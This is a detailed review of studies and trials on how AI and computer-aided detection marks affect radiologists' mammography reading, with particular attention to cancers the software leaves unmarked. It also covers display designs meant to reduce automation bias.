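The general explanation is probably weaker than that suggests. The 14 normal cases all had false marks, which should have increased recalls if the marks had any effect on their own. Something instead made readers less worried about these women, and the scores may be part of the reason. AuntMinnie shows one of the cases, a normal mammogram with two marks that scored 35 and one that scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading without AI, but only two did with it. Readers may take a score of 10 or 35 out of 100 as a sign that cancer is unlikely. Some may also have been worried about a different spot and felt reassured when the software did not mark it.

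In either case, the AI would have caused the fall in recalls of healthy women as well as the fall in recalls of women with cancer. Readers would have been trusting the software's low level of suspicion, which was justified for the normal cases and mistaken for the cancers. If readers were following the software, they should have recalled at least as many of the 26 correctly marked cancers as before, whereas if they had become more cautious about recalling anyone, they should have recalled fewer. The abstract gives no sensitivity for these cancers. Repeating the experiment with half of the readers starting with AI would settle the matter more firmly.

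The typical reader had a specificity of 39% on the falsely marked cases, and so wanted to recall most of these healthy women. The cases were plainly very hard, with or without marks. Hall took a more favorable view, writing that the radiologists handled false marks well and kept good specificity.

The readers also had little experience with the software, and long use could make the effect smaller or larger. In an editorial on the study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worried that radiologists used to software that works well might not notice if an update to it, or to the mammography machine, made it perform worse. Something similar happened to the readers of Alberdi's 60-case set.

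In a pilot study, Taib and colleagues advised manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also warned against adding marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more, though the cases with many marks may also have been harder to read. Lowering the detection threshold would catch more cancers but add marks, so meeting both goals would require a detector that is better at telling cancers from normal tissue.

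### Better accuracy with a narrower search

A larger eye-tracking study a year earlier had produced much more favourable results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues asked 12 radiologists from ten institutions to read 150 examinations with and without Transpara. Half of the women had cancer.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | P value |
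|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |

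The first row shows a measure of overall accuracy, the chance that a reader will rate a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. A value of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The radiologists became clearly better at ranking the cases. Their sensitivity and specificity also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The readers also looked at about a seventh less of the breast and spent more time on the cancers. Gommers and colleagues called this a more efficient search, but it is efficient only when the software marks the right place. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports the researchers' concern that drawing readers' eyes to suspicious areas could lead to automation bias.

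The results from Nijmegen and Nottingham are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all 75 cancers, and a good detector will have marked most of them. Taib's main figure covers only the cancers that the software missed. If Transpara left a tenth of the 75 cancers unmarked, and the radiologists' sensitivity on those fell by 32 points, as in Nottingham, a gain of just under ten points on the marked cancers would still produce the overall rise of 5.5 points that Gommers and colleagues observed. Their study is therefore good evidence that radiologists read better on average with this software, but it provides very little evidence about the cancers the software misses.

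Gommers argued in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that the risk from AI errors is relatively low, because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. That is fair for a woman chosen at random, but it offers little reassurance to a woman whose cancer the software has missed, because the detector's general accuracy leads a reader to trust it in her case.

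Gommers also said that low scores seemed to reassure the radiologists and help them move quickly through clearly normal cases. That reassurance could be stronger in a clinic than in an experiment where half of the women have cancer. The tendency to miss cancers when they are rare could also be stronger in a clinic. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School raised this tendency in an editorial on the study, which Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quoted.

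The effect of marks on readers' gaze varies between studies. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, readers who saw boxes from the start spent longer on each image and looked at the abnormality sooner. Neither effect was detectable in the mammography study.

### When the AI reads first

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that radiologists were more sceptical of AI than of one another. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or the detector Breast-SlimView read each case first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed the cases and could accept, delete or add boxes. The boxes looked the same whoever had drawn them, and the researchers revealed the first reader's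 identity in a random half of the cases.

When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who had read first (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%).

Most of the extra corrections were of false alarms, so this need not contradict the Nottingham result. Taib's readers also recalled fewer of the falsely marked women when they had AI. Sossavi and colleagues report only a combined figure for missed cancers. The second readers found 20 of the 52 that a first reader, human or AI, had left without a box. The AI's share can't be worked out because the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many cancers the AI missed. One table lists eight out of 95, but the stated sensitivity of 83.6% implies about twice as many.

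Scepticism also led the second readers to delete 13 correct boxes around cancers, all of them drawn by the AI. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did, and the 13 deletions are enough to explain the difference. The second readers had good reason to doubt the AI's boxes, because it had raised many false alarms at the setting used and they had seen a summary of its accuracy and common failures beforehand.

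The study included no readings by the second radiologist alone. A radiologist who sees no box from a human colleague may also be reassured, so comparing the two kinds of first reader could miss a loss that both cause. To detect that loss, the researchers would have needed the same four radiologists to read the missed cancers without anyone's boxes, as Taib's readers did in their first round.

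## Cancer detection in screening programmes that used marks

Screening programmes seldom have the same mammogram read both with and without marks. Researchers instead compare groups of women, counting the cancers that readers found and those that appeared later. Because few women have cancer, these totals would change noticeably only if marks caused readers to miss many more of the unmarked cancers.

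### Older CAD in American clinics

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published an early large comparison in 2007, using records of 222,135 women screened between 1998 and 2002 at 43 mammography facilities in three US states. Seven of the facilities adopted the R2 ImageChecker during those years. About half of the 43 sometimes had a second radiologist read a case.

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
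|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Mammograms leading to recall | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

In Fenton's study, radiologists recalled many more women with CAD than without it but found almost exactly as many cancers. The fall in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. The study is one reason enthusiasm for CAD faded, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

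In the last two rows, detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, rose by a third, while detection of invasive cancers fell by 12%. In situ cancers often appear as calcifications, which the software was good at marking. The marks may therefore have helped readers find in situ cancers and hindered them in finding invasive ones, but neither change was significant, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

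The study was far too small to detect a drop in sensitivity for unmarked cancers. Only 156 women had cancer in the months when the facilities used CAD. If the software left a fifth of those cancers unmarked, a drop as large as the one in Taplin's experiment would mean about two more missed cancers. Fenton's team estimated that reliably testing even CAD's effect on overall sensitivity would require about 750,000 mammograms.

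Fenton's next, larger study covered 1.6 million mammograms from seven states, as Yee (2011) reported in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, and 684,956 women, according to a summary of *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. Specificity was again lower with CAD. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same with and without CAD, and so were the tumours' stage, size and how often they had reached the lymph nodes.

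These mammograms were on film. In 2015, researchers from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, the network that had supplied Fenton's data, published a comparison of 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, so the extra recalls seen with film did not appear. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and there were 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

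Among 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, often because they worked at several sites, sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. After adjustment for the women's characteristics, the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Differences in skill between radiologists can't explain this, because each radiologist was compared with themselves.

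Missed unmarked cancers probably can't explain all of the 6.3-point gap in sensitivity either. If the marks made no difference to marked cancers, and the software marked 90% of all cancers, sensitivity for the other 10% would have to fall by 63 points to lower the average by 6.3. That is more than the 37% to 57% of unmarked cancers that unaided readers found in the older experiments. If the software marked only 80%, sensitivity for the rest would have to fall by about 32 points, which is possible but very large. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the women, or clinics using CAD more often for difficult cases. The researchers urged caution about this subgroup and pointed to Taplin's finding as a possible explanation, but none of the three studies gave separate results for cancers that the software left unmarked.

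Some American programmes had better results. ITN (2008) described a large programme in which a single reader using CAD had higher sensitivity than the first of two readers working without it, with only a small increase in recalls. The comparison may favour CAD, because a first reader who knows a colleague will check the case could be less careful than someone reading alone.

### One reader with CAD or two without

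*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the main results of the English CADET II trial, which tested whether CAD could replace the second reader. The researchers enrolled 31,057 women at three centres. They arranged for most of the women's films to be read once by two people without CAD and once by one person with it, which produced paired results for 28,204 women.

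Two readers found 199 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. Both methods found 170 of these cancers, only the two readers found 29, and only the reader with CAD found 28. The reader with CAD recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* likewise reported that each method caught cancers that the other missed.

The trial's sensitivity of about 87% for each method is a share of the 227 cancers that at least one method found. That total excludes any cancers that the reader using CAD and the two other readers all missed, including any that CAD did not mark.

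Unlike the American studies, CADET II checked where the marks were. A later review of the 227 cancers found that the software had correctly marked all of those that appeared as calcifications and 87% of those that appeared as masses, but only half of those that appeared as distorted tissue. Overall it marked about 88%, leaving roughly 27 unmarked. Double reading picked up more of the distortions than single reading with CAD.

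This result could mean that readers using CAD missed more of the cancers it left unmarked, but it could also reflect the lack of a second reader. Only about 14 of the cancers were distortions. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would also have needed to test a single reader without CAD.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence about newer software comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The software was Transpara 1.7, the same version used in the German study.

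In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, readers could see the software's risk score, from 1 to 10, from the start in every case. The software provided marks only for scores of 8, 9 and 10, and readers were supposed to look at the images without them first. Two radiologists read each mammogram with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment. One radiologist read each of the others. About three-quarters of the women had a score of 7 or below, so a single radiologist read their mammograms without marks.

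Lång's team wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them less inclined to dismiss a cancer. But a radiologist who is less inclined to recall women with low scores is also more likely to dismiss a cancer that was wrongly given a low score.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers that readers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) gives the exact number of interval cancers.

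| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms barely changed. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. At an interim check after 80,000 women had been screened, the increase in cancers found was 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase grew because radiologists got used to the software and perhaps came to trust it more.

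The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and it did, but it did not establish that AI reduces them. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, wrote of a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result is weaker than some headlines implied.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret because the two groups had different numbers of known cancers. Trial sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet the known total was 420 with AI and 355 without. The control group probably had many cancers like the 65 extra ones that went undetected and had not yet caused symptoms. Others of the 65 may never have caused symptoms, and some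 of the difference may be chance. Removing 65 screen-detected cancers from the AI group would lower its sensitivity to 76.9%, about three points above the control group instead of nearly seven. Finding cancers early is valuable, but the 76 additional cancers found at screening have so far been matched by only 11 fewer interval cancers.

### Other prospective studies

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists could not see the AI's results when they first read a mammogram, so missing marks could not have affected those readings. Lehnen and colleagues explain that the software acted as a separate reader, sending high-scoring cases to a consensus meeting even when no radiologist had been concerned. Radiologists did see the AI's findings at that meeting, so missing marks could have affected their decisions there.

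In that study of 55,581 women and a Hungarian one of 15,953, one reader with AI found 4–5% more cancers than two readers without it. Hernström and colleagues suspect that MASAI's gain was larger partly because its readers could see the scores and marks. If so, displaying them helps readers find marked cancers, even though it might also lead them to miss unmarked ones. But the studies used different software, so the display may not be the reason.

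Spanish researchers gave both readers AI support in a study of 11,998 women. Among those screened with ordinary mammography, cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recalls from 6.2% to 6.6%. The comparison group was similar women screened earlier, so other changes over time could have contributed.

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger, with more than 460,000 women at 12 screening sites, but it was not randomised. Two radiologists read each mammogram and chose whether to use the AI. The software labelled mammograms it rated as very likely normal. It also raised an alert and showed the suspicious area when a radiologist was about to dismiss a mammogram it rated as highly suspicious. Cancer detection was 18% higher with AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was 20% higher, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's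 position paper. The panel also cites another non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17% and false alarms fell by 32%.

A "normal" label on a mammogram is more explicit than a missing mark, so PRAIM's readers had at least as much reason as MASAI's to read less carefully when the software missed a cancer. The alerts work more like marks shown after a first unaided reading, because they appear only after the radiologist has reached a view.

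Less specialised readers may gain the most from marks. In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, general radiologists approached the cancer detection rates of breast specialists. But a general radiologist could match a specialist's average detection rate by finding nearly all of the marked cancers and few of the unmarked ones.

### How detection can rise while readers miss more unmarked cancers

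These overall rates don't show how readers did on unmarked cancers. As in the reader studies, gains on marked cancers could be masking a loss on unmarked ones. The table illustrates this with MASAI's numbers. The first row shows the control group, in which readers missed 93 of 355 cancers. The other rows show two ways readers with AI could have missed 82 of the same 355. The division into 285 marked and 70 unmarked cancers is hypothetical, as are the detection rates within each group.

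| | Found, of 285 marked | Found, of 70 unmarked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 234 (82%) | 28 (40%) | 93 |
| With AI, no loss on unmarked cancers | 245 (86%) | 28 (40%) | 82 |
| With AI, half of the unmarked finds lost | 259 (91%) | 14 (20%) | 82 |

In the last row, readers find half as many unmarked cancers as they would without AI, but the programme still misses 11 fewer cancers overall. A health service choosing between the first and last rows should probably choose the last, even though its readers would miss cancers in 14 women that they would have found without AI.

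Even if readers had detected no more of the marked cancers, missing those 14 would have raised the number of interval cancers by at most 15%. MASAI's confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%.

### What interval cancers can reveal

Interval cancers are still the best measure these trials have of missed cancers. Counts of cancers found at screening leave out those that readers overlooked, but a missed cancer that grows quickly will appear as an interval cancer whether or not the software marked it. Interval cancers also tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. MASAI had fewer invasive interval cancers with AI than without (75 against 89), fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59).

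Many interval cancers, however, are not visible on the screening mammogram. Radiologists in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* judged that 8 of the 46 cancers they reviewed (17%) had been plainly missed, 10 had left faint but significant signs, 9 had left only non-specific signs, and 19 (41%) had left none. No reader could have found those 19, with or without AI. Such cancers add to the interval cancers in both groups of a trial, which makes a real difference in missed cancers harder to see.

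In the same review, the AI had marked the right place in 16 of the 46 interval cancers and only a wrong place in 11. The other 19 had low scores. About two-thirds of the interval cancers therefore had no mark at the right place, a far higher share than among cancers found at screening.

Newer software may not detect many more of the cancers that radiologists do not find at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that two unaided radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

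A slow-growing cancer that a reader misses may cause no symptoms before the woman's next screening appointment. If another reader finds it then, it counts as a detection for that round and not as an interval cancer. If readers missed more of these cancers, the only sign would be larger tumours at the next screen. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next round.

MASAI's last participants had their mammograms in December 2022, the two-year follow-up ended in December 2024, and the results appeared in January 2026. Software can change several times in that period. Comparisons between countries are difficult because a programme that screens every year leaves less time for interval cancers to appear than one that screens every two or three years.

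Reviewers also can't tell from an interval cancer what the same reader would have done unaided. If a radiologist dismissed a mammogram that AI had given a low score and the woman developed cancer a year later, reviewers can establish that the cancer was visible, but not that the low score caused the error. Unaided radiologists miss visible cancers too. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screen.

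### How much reassurance the trials offer

In MASAI, more than nine in ten women in the AI group had no second reader, so any harm from that would have added to any harm from unmarked cancers. Interval cancers still did not rise by as much as 20%, and the best estimate is that they fell. Even if readers missed more of the unmarked cancers, women in the AI group were probably no worse off on average. A reader study with 14 unmarked cancers among 60 cases can't show whether women are worse off on average, which is what most of them would want to know.

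The radiologists also used their own judgement. They recalled only 39% of the women whom the software placed in roughly the top 1% for risk, although they had been told to recall all of them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

There is also some indirect evidence about cancers with lower scores. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had the top score. If that was also true of the 203 cancers found by double reading in the first 80,000 women, 20 to 26 would have had a lower score. With AI, single readers found 36 such cancers in a group of the same size, so detection of these cancers does not appear to have fallen steeply. But 30 of the 36 had a score of 8 or 9, so the software may have marked them.

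The other six cancers came from the 30,464 women with scores of 7 or below, for whom the readers saw no marks. Nobody yet knows how many cancers double reading would have found in these women. If it would have found twelve, the readers with AI missed half of them, but this would have lowered the trial's overall detection rate by only 0.15 per 1,000 women.

Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was one type that readers found less often with AI (31 cancers, compared with 40 in the control group). The Spanish study had a similar result, also with small numbers. Chance could easily account for the Swedish difference (the confidence interval for the ratio is 0.48 to 1.23), and Hernström and colleagues mention a retrospective study that did not support the idea that lobular cancers get low scores. Still, if readers were missing more unmarked cancers, this would probably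 first appear as a shortfall in one subtle type like this.

Lång and colleagues argued in their safety analysis that the AI had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate was unchanged. That is evidence only against errors of commission, because a reader who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers and may well raise fewer false alarms. The team warned that over-reliance could grow with time. MASAI covered a single screening round with 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one reading centre.

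Lång's group can answer the question more directly by running the AI on the control group's mammograms, which they did not do during the trial. Lång said in January 2026 that they were now doing this. They will then be able to compare how many cancers readers found among women with low scores in each group. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which had been visible.

Among women with low scores, one group had a single reader with AI and the other had two readers without it, so a shortfall in that comparison could still be due to either the AI or the lack of a second reader. The researchers might be able to separate these causes using the control group's first readings, which radiologists made without the AI's score or a colleague's opinion. If those assessments are on file, the researchers could compare them with the single AI-supported readings of women with equally low scores.

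## Ways of showing marks that reduce the loss

A screening centre that uses CAD can choose when readers see the marks, how many they see and what to tell them about the software's errors. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly on students searching simplified images. Some designs reduce misses when a mark appears in the wrong place. There is less evidence that any of them helps when an image containing a cancer has no marks.

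### Deciding before the marks appear

Manufacturers already tell readers to look at the images first, but readers can follow that instruction loosely. A stricter design requires readers to record a decision before any marks appear. The marks then can't influence the first search, and the centre can see whether readers later withdraw recalls because a mark is missing.

Readers may still search less because they know that marks are coming, as the volunteers in the eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues did.

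In 2022, the Warwick laboratory that had run the red-box experiments compared immediate and delayed boxes. Twenty young volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms with the boxes showing from the start, and another 1,000 on which the boxes appeared only after they had answered, when they could change their answer. A tenth of the images contained a cancer, and the boxes on these images were correct, misplaced or missing as often as in the earlier experiments.

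With delayed boxes, the volunteers missed 21% of the cancers instead of 29%, and they raised no more false alarms. The improvement came mainly from images with a misplaced box. The delay made no significant difference on cancer images with no box. However, the volunteers missed 11% of the correctly boxed cancers when the boxes were delayed, compared with 6% when the boxes were there from the start. Some volunteers may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

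The volunteers probably found the cancers outside the misplaced boxes during the first search, when there was no box to distract them. They spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, which left little time for a new search. This isn't certain, because they only had to say whether an image contained a cancer, so anyone who mistook the boxed area for one still got the answer right. But delayed boxes didn't cause more false alarms on normal images with a box, as they should have if they had fooled the volunteers more often.

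The value of the delay depends on how many cancers the software marks. By the break-even formula used earlier, these volunteers would find more cancers with delayed boxes only if the software correctly marked fewer than about 74% to 85% of them. The range reflects two ways of reading the published averages, both of which assume that half of the remaining cancers have a misplaced box. If the software marked 90%, the volunteers would find more cancers with immediate boxes. Radiologists might be less inclined to dismiss a correct mark that appears late, which would make the delay more worthwhile.

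The evidence from radiologists is not very encouraging, though. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists adopted a wrong AI category almost as often after recording their own reading as when they saw the AI's category first. Recording a reading first might protect better against a missing mark, which gives readers no alternative answer to adopt. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists looked at more of the breast before they switched on the marks than afterwards, so an unaided first look does at least widen their search. In 2025, RSNA reported that Gommers's team was running more experiments on whether to show AI findings immediately or on request.

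### Marks on request

In an interactive system, the marks stay hidden until the reader clicks on a spot that looks suspicious. If the software has a finding there, it shows the outline and a score, and otherwise it shows nothing. Readers see false marks only in places they were already considering, so these marks can't pull their attention elsewhere.

In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), Samulski and colleagues tested this design with four screening radiologists and five other people who had some skill in reading mammograms. All nine read 120 cases with and without the system. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that the original readers had missed. Sensitivity rose from 25.1% without the system to 34.8% with it (P = 0.012), while reading time hardly changed (84.7 seconds per case without the marks and 85.9 with them). Both sensitivities are low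 because the cancers were subtle and the measure counted only those that readers located correctly, at thresholds that would recall fewer than a tenth of the healthy women.

The radiologists gained much less than the non-radiologists. Their sensitivity rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the marks. The non-radiologists' sensitivity rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. Using a formula to combine each reader's suspicion score with the software's score gave the radiologists an average sensitivity of 32.7%, so they may have given the software too little weight, although four people are too few to be sure.

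A larger comparison, *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013), also tested ordinary marks. Nine radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, once with ordinary marks and once with marks on request. Accuracy, measured by how well readers located cancers while raising few false alarms, was 0.57 for unaided reading and 0.62 with marks on request (P = 0.009), and ordinary marks did not change it.

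Hiding the marks may not explain all of this difference, because only the marks on request came with suspicion scores, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. The unaided figure came from the first part of the sessions with ordinary marks, when readers knew that marks would follow. If that made them less careful, the figure understates how well they would read without CAD.

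AuntMinnieEurope also gives a sensitivity of 84% (67 of 80 cancers) with ordinary marks and 91% (73 of 80) with marks on request, and attributes both figures to the readers. An average over twelve readers would rarely be a whole number of cancers both times, so the figures may instead be the shares of cancers that the software marked. Software can run at a lower threshold when its marks stay hidden until requested, because most of the extra false marks will never appear. In the 2010 experiment, the software produced an average of two false findings per image, and readers left half of them hidden.

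Marks that appear only when a reader clicks on a spot help the reader judge that spot, but they can't help with a cancer the reader hasn't noticed. In the 2010 experiment, the average reader neither clicked on nor reported about five of the computer's 41 correct findings, and the average for radiologists was 6.5. Ordinary marks, which appear without a click, would have pointed these out, but in the UK trial such marks didn't help readers catch many cancers they would otherwise have missed.

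Readers could also give more weight to a missing mark when they click on a spot and get no response. With ordinary marks, a reader may not think about why a particular area has none. With marks on request, the reader has checked that exact area and received what looks like an answer. If the detector has low sensitivity, readers could then dismiss many correct suspicions, even though the marks never distract them.

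In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) asked just over forty volunteers to search synthetic images for clusters of calcifications. The volunteers could click on a spot to see whether the software had marked it, and marks were available for 90% of the clusters. A typical volunteer clicked on more than 100 spots that had no mark, then reported about 1% of them as clusters. Most of those spots probably contained no cluster. But each set of images had only four unmarked clusters, too few to tell how often the lack of a mark led someone to dismiss a real one.

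The marks did not improve the volunteers' performance. The share of clusters they found was 67.3% without marks and 65.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The typical volunteer opened only 15 of the 36 correct marks, so the software had limited opportunity to help.

### An experiment that removed the cost of missing marks

The main results from the two Dutch experiments are averages over marked and unmarked cancers, so they don't show whether marks on request prevent the loss on unmarked ones. In *Worse in real life* (2020), Drew, Guthrie and Reback examined unmarked targets separately. Their participants, University of Utah students, searched for a T among Ls and imperfect Ts.

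AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes the two experiments. In the first, 30 students searched with and without ordinary marks, in blocks where either 50% or 10% of the images contained a target. The marks made the students more likely to miss a target that the software had missed, and this effect was larger when targets were rare.

In the second experiment, 31 other students did the same task, but they saw the software's finding, in a text box, only after selecting a region. These students did not detectably miss more of the unmarked targets with CAD than without it. CAD gave them a small but significant benefit when targets were rare, but not when they were common.

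Drew and colleagues had suspected that people who expect a mark on every target demand more evidence before reporting an unmarked one. Students who had to choose a region themselves could not use a lack of marks to decide where to look. The experiment is the most direct evidence that a display can remove the loss on unmarked targets, but with only 31 students it could have missed a modest loss. Letters are also much easier to recognise than cancers, so the students had less need to rely on the software in doubtful cases. A radiologist who selects a vague density and gets no response has more reason to defer to the software.

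Showing marks on request also works only if people request them. Drew's students earned points for good performance, which gave them a reason to use the system. The Warwick laboratory tried a version without points, in which 19 volunteers first gave an answer and could then choose to see the boxes. They chose to see them for only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present.

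When the boxes did not appear automatically, the volunteers missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when they did, mainly because they missed more of the correctly boxed ones. Their false-alarm rate was 17%, compared with 30% with automatic boxes. On cancers with no box or a misplaced one, the two displays did not differ significantly. Some volunteers were also careless, since about 14% of all responses came within a fifth of a second.

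### Messages about the whole image

Software can also give readers a message about the whole image without marking any spot. If readers miss unmarked cancers only because marks draw their eyes elsewhere, such messages should prevent the loss.

The Warwick laboratory tested this in 2024 with 152 volunteers in four groups. Each volunteer saw 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer, and the software flagged 20 of those 30. One group saw the words "Cancer Present" on flagged images and no message on the others. A second group saw "Cancer Likely" instead. The other two groups saw a message on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on those the software had not flagged.

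Overall, the volunteers missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them, even though there was nothing on the breast image to distract them. The gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider when every image carried a message, and wider with "present" and "absent" than with the less certain wording. People therefore seem to rely more on an explicit message that no cancer is present than on the lack of a message, which is a reason for caution about the "normal" labels in Germany's PRAIM study.

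The result for wording is less reliable. Volunteers who saw "Cancer Likely" only on flagged images missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and the researchers could not explain why. The group that saw "Cancer Present" only on flagged images missed the fewest cancers overall. False alarms did not differ between the groups. No group worked without software, so the experiment can't show whether any message was better than none.

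A numerical score for the whole image can also change how long people look. In a second experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, 43 volunteers viewed images with marks shown on request, both with and without an overall score from 1 to 10. They spent an average of 15.7 seconds on each image with the score and 13.9 seconds without it. They spent more time on images with high scores and less on those with low scores. They also raised at least a third more false alarms on images that scored above 7. The score did not significantly improve sensitivity.

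Unmarked cancers often have low scores, so readers who spend less time on low-scoring images would be expected to miss more of these cancers. The experiment could not measure this effect, because each lower score appeared on at most three of the 40 target images. Readers in the MASAI trial saw such a score from the start.

### Warning readers about errors

A centre could keep the display as it is and warn readers that the software makes mistakes. In 2023, the Warwick laboratory published three experiments on warnings, each with 40 volunteers. Half of the volunteers read that the boxes were helpful, and the other half read about the dangers of the boxes.

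In the first experiment, a mild warning that boxes could cause people to miss cancers if used wrongly had no detectable effect. In the second, where half of the images contained a cancer, a much blunter warning said that the boxes were often wrong and told people to ignore them. Volunteers who read this warning missed fewer of the cancers outside a misplaced box than those who had been encouraged to use the boxes. On images with no box, the two groups missed about the same number of cancers.

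In the third experiment, where only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the blunt warning no longer reduced misses significantly, but it did reduce false alarms on normal images with a box. In both experiments, people who had read the warning missed about as few correctly boxed cancers as the other participants, so they clearly had not managed to ignore the boxes.

The comparison may also exaggerate the warning's benefit, because the other group was told to use the boxes and may have relied on them more than people given neutral instructions would. A centre that buys the software can hardly tell its readers to ignore it. Milder warnings, like those already in the manufacturers' manuals, are more like the one that had no effect.

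### Lower thresholds and weaker marks

Lowering the detection threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked. The ImageChecker left about six cancers in 80 unmarked at its lowest threshold and ten at its highest. Readers would therefore lose fewer cancers overall at the lowest threshold, unless the loss on each unmarked cancer grew by more than about 70%.

Hologic's lowest threshold would probably reduce the number of cancers that readers lose, even though it adds false marks. Extra false marks nearly doubled the losses of unmarked cancers in the Pittsburgh experiment, but that experiment raised the number of false marks from about two per four-image case to about eight. Hologic's lowest threshold raises it only from one to two.

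The extra marks also take time. Schwartz and colleagues timed ten radiologists reading 1,832 screening mammograms during ordinary weekend work. Each additional mark lengthened the reading by 4.35%, after adjustment for breast density, the number of images and the radiologist's conclusion. A two-minute reading would take about five seconds longer with one mark than with none. The researchers had expected radiologists to start ignoring the marks when there were many of them.

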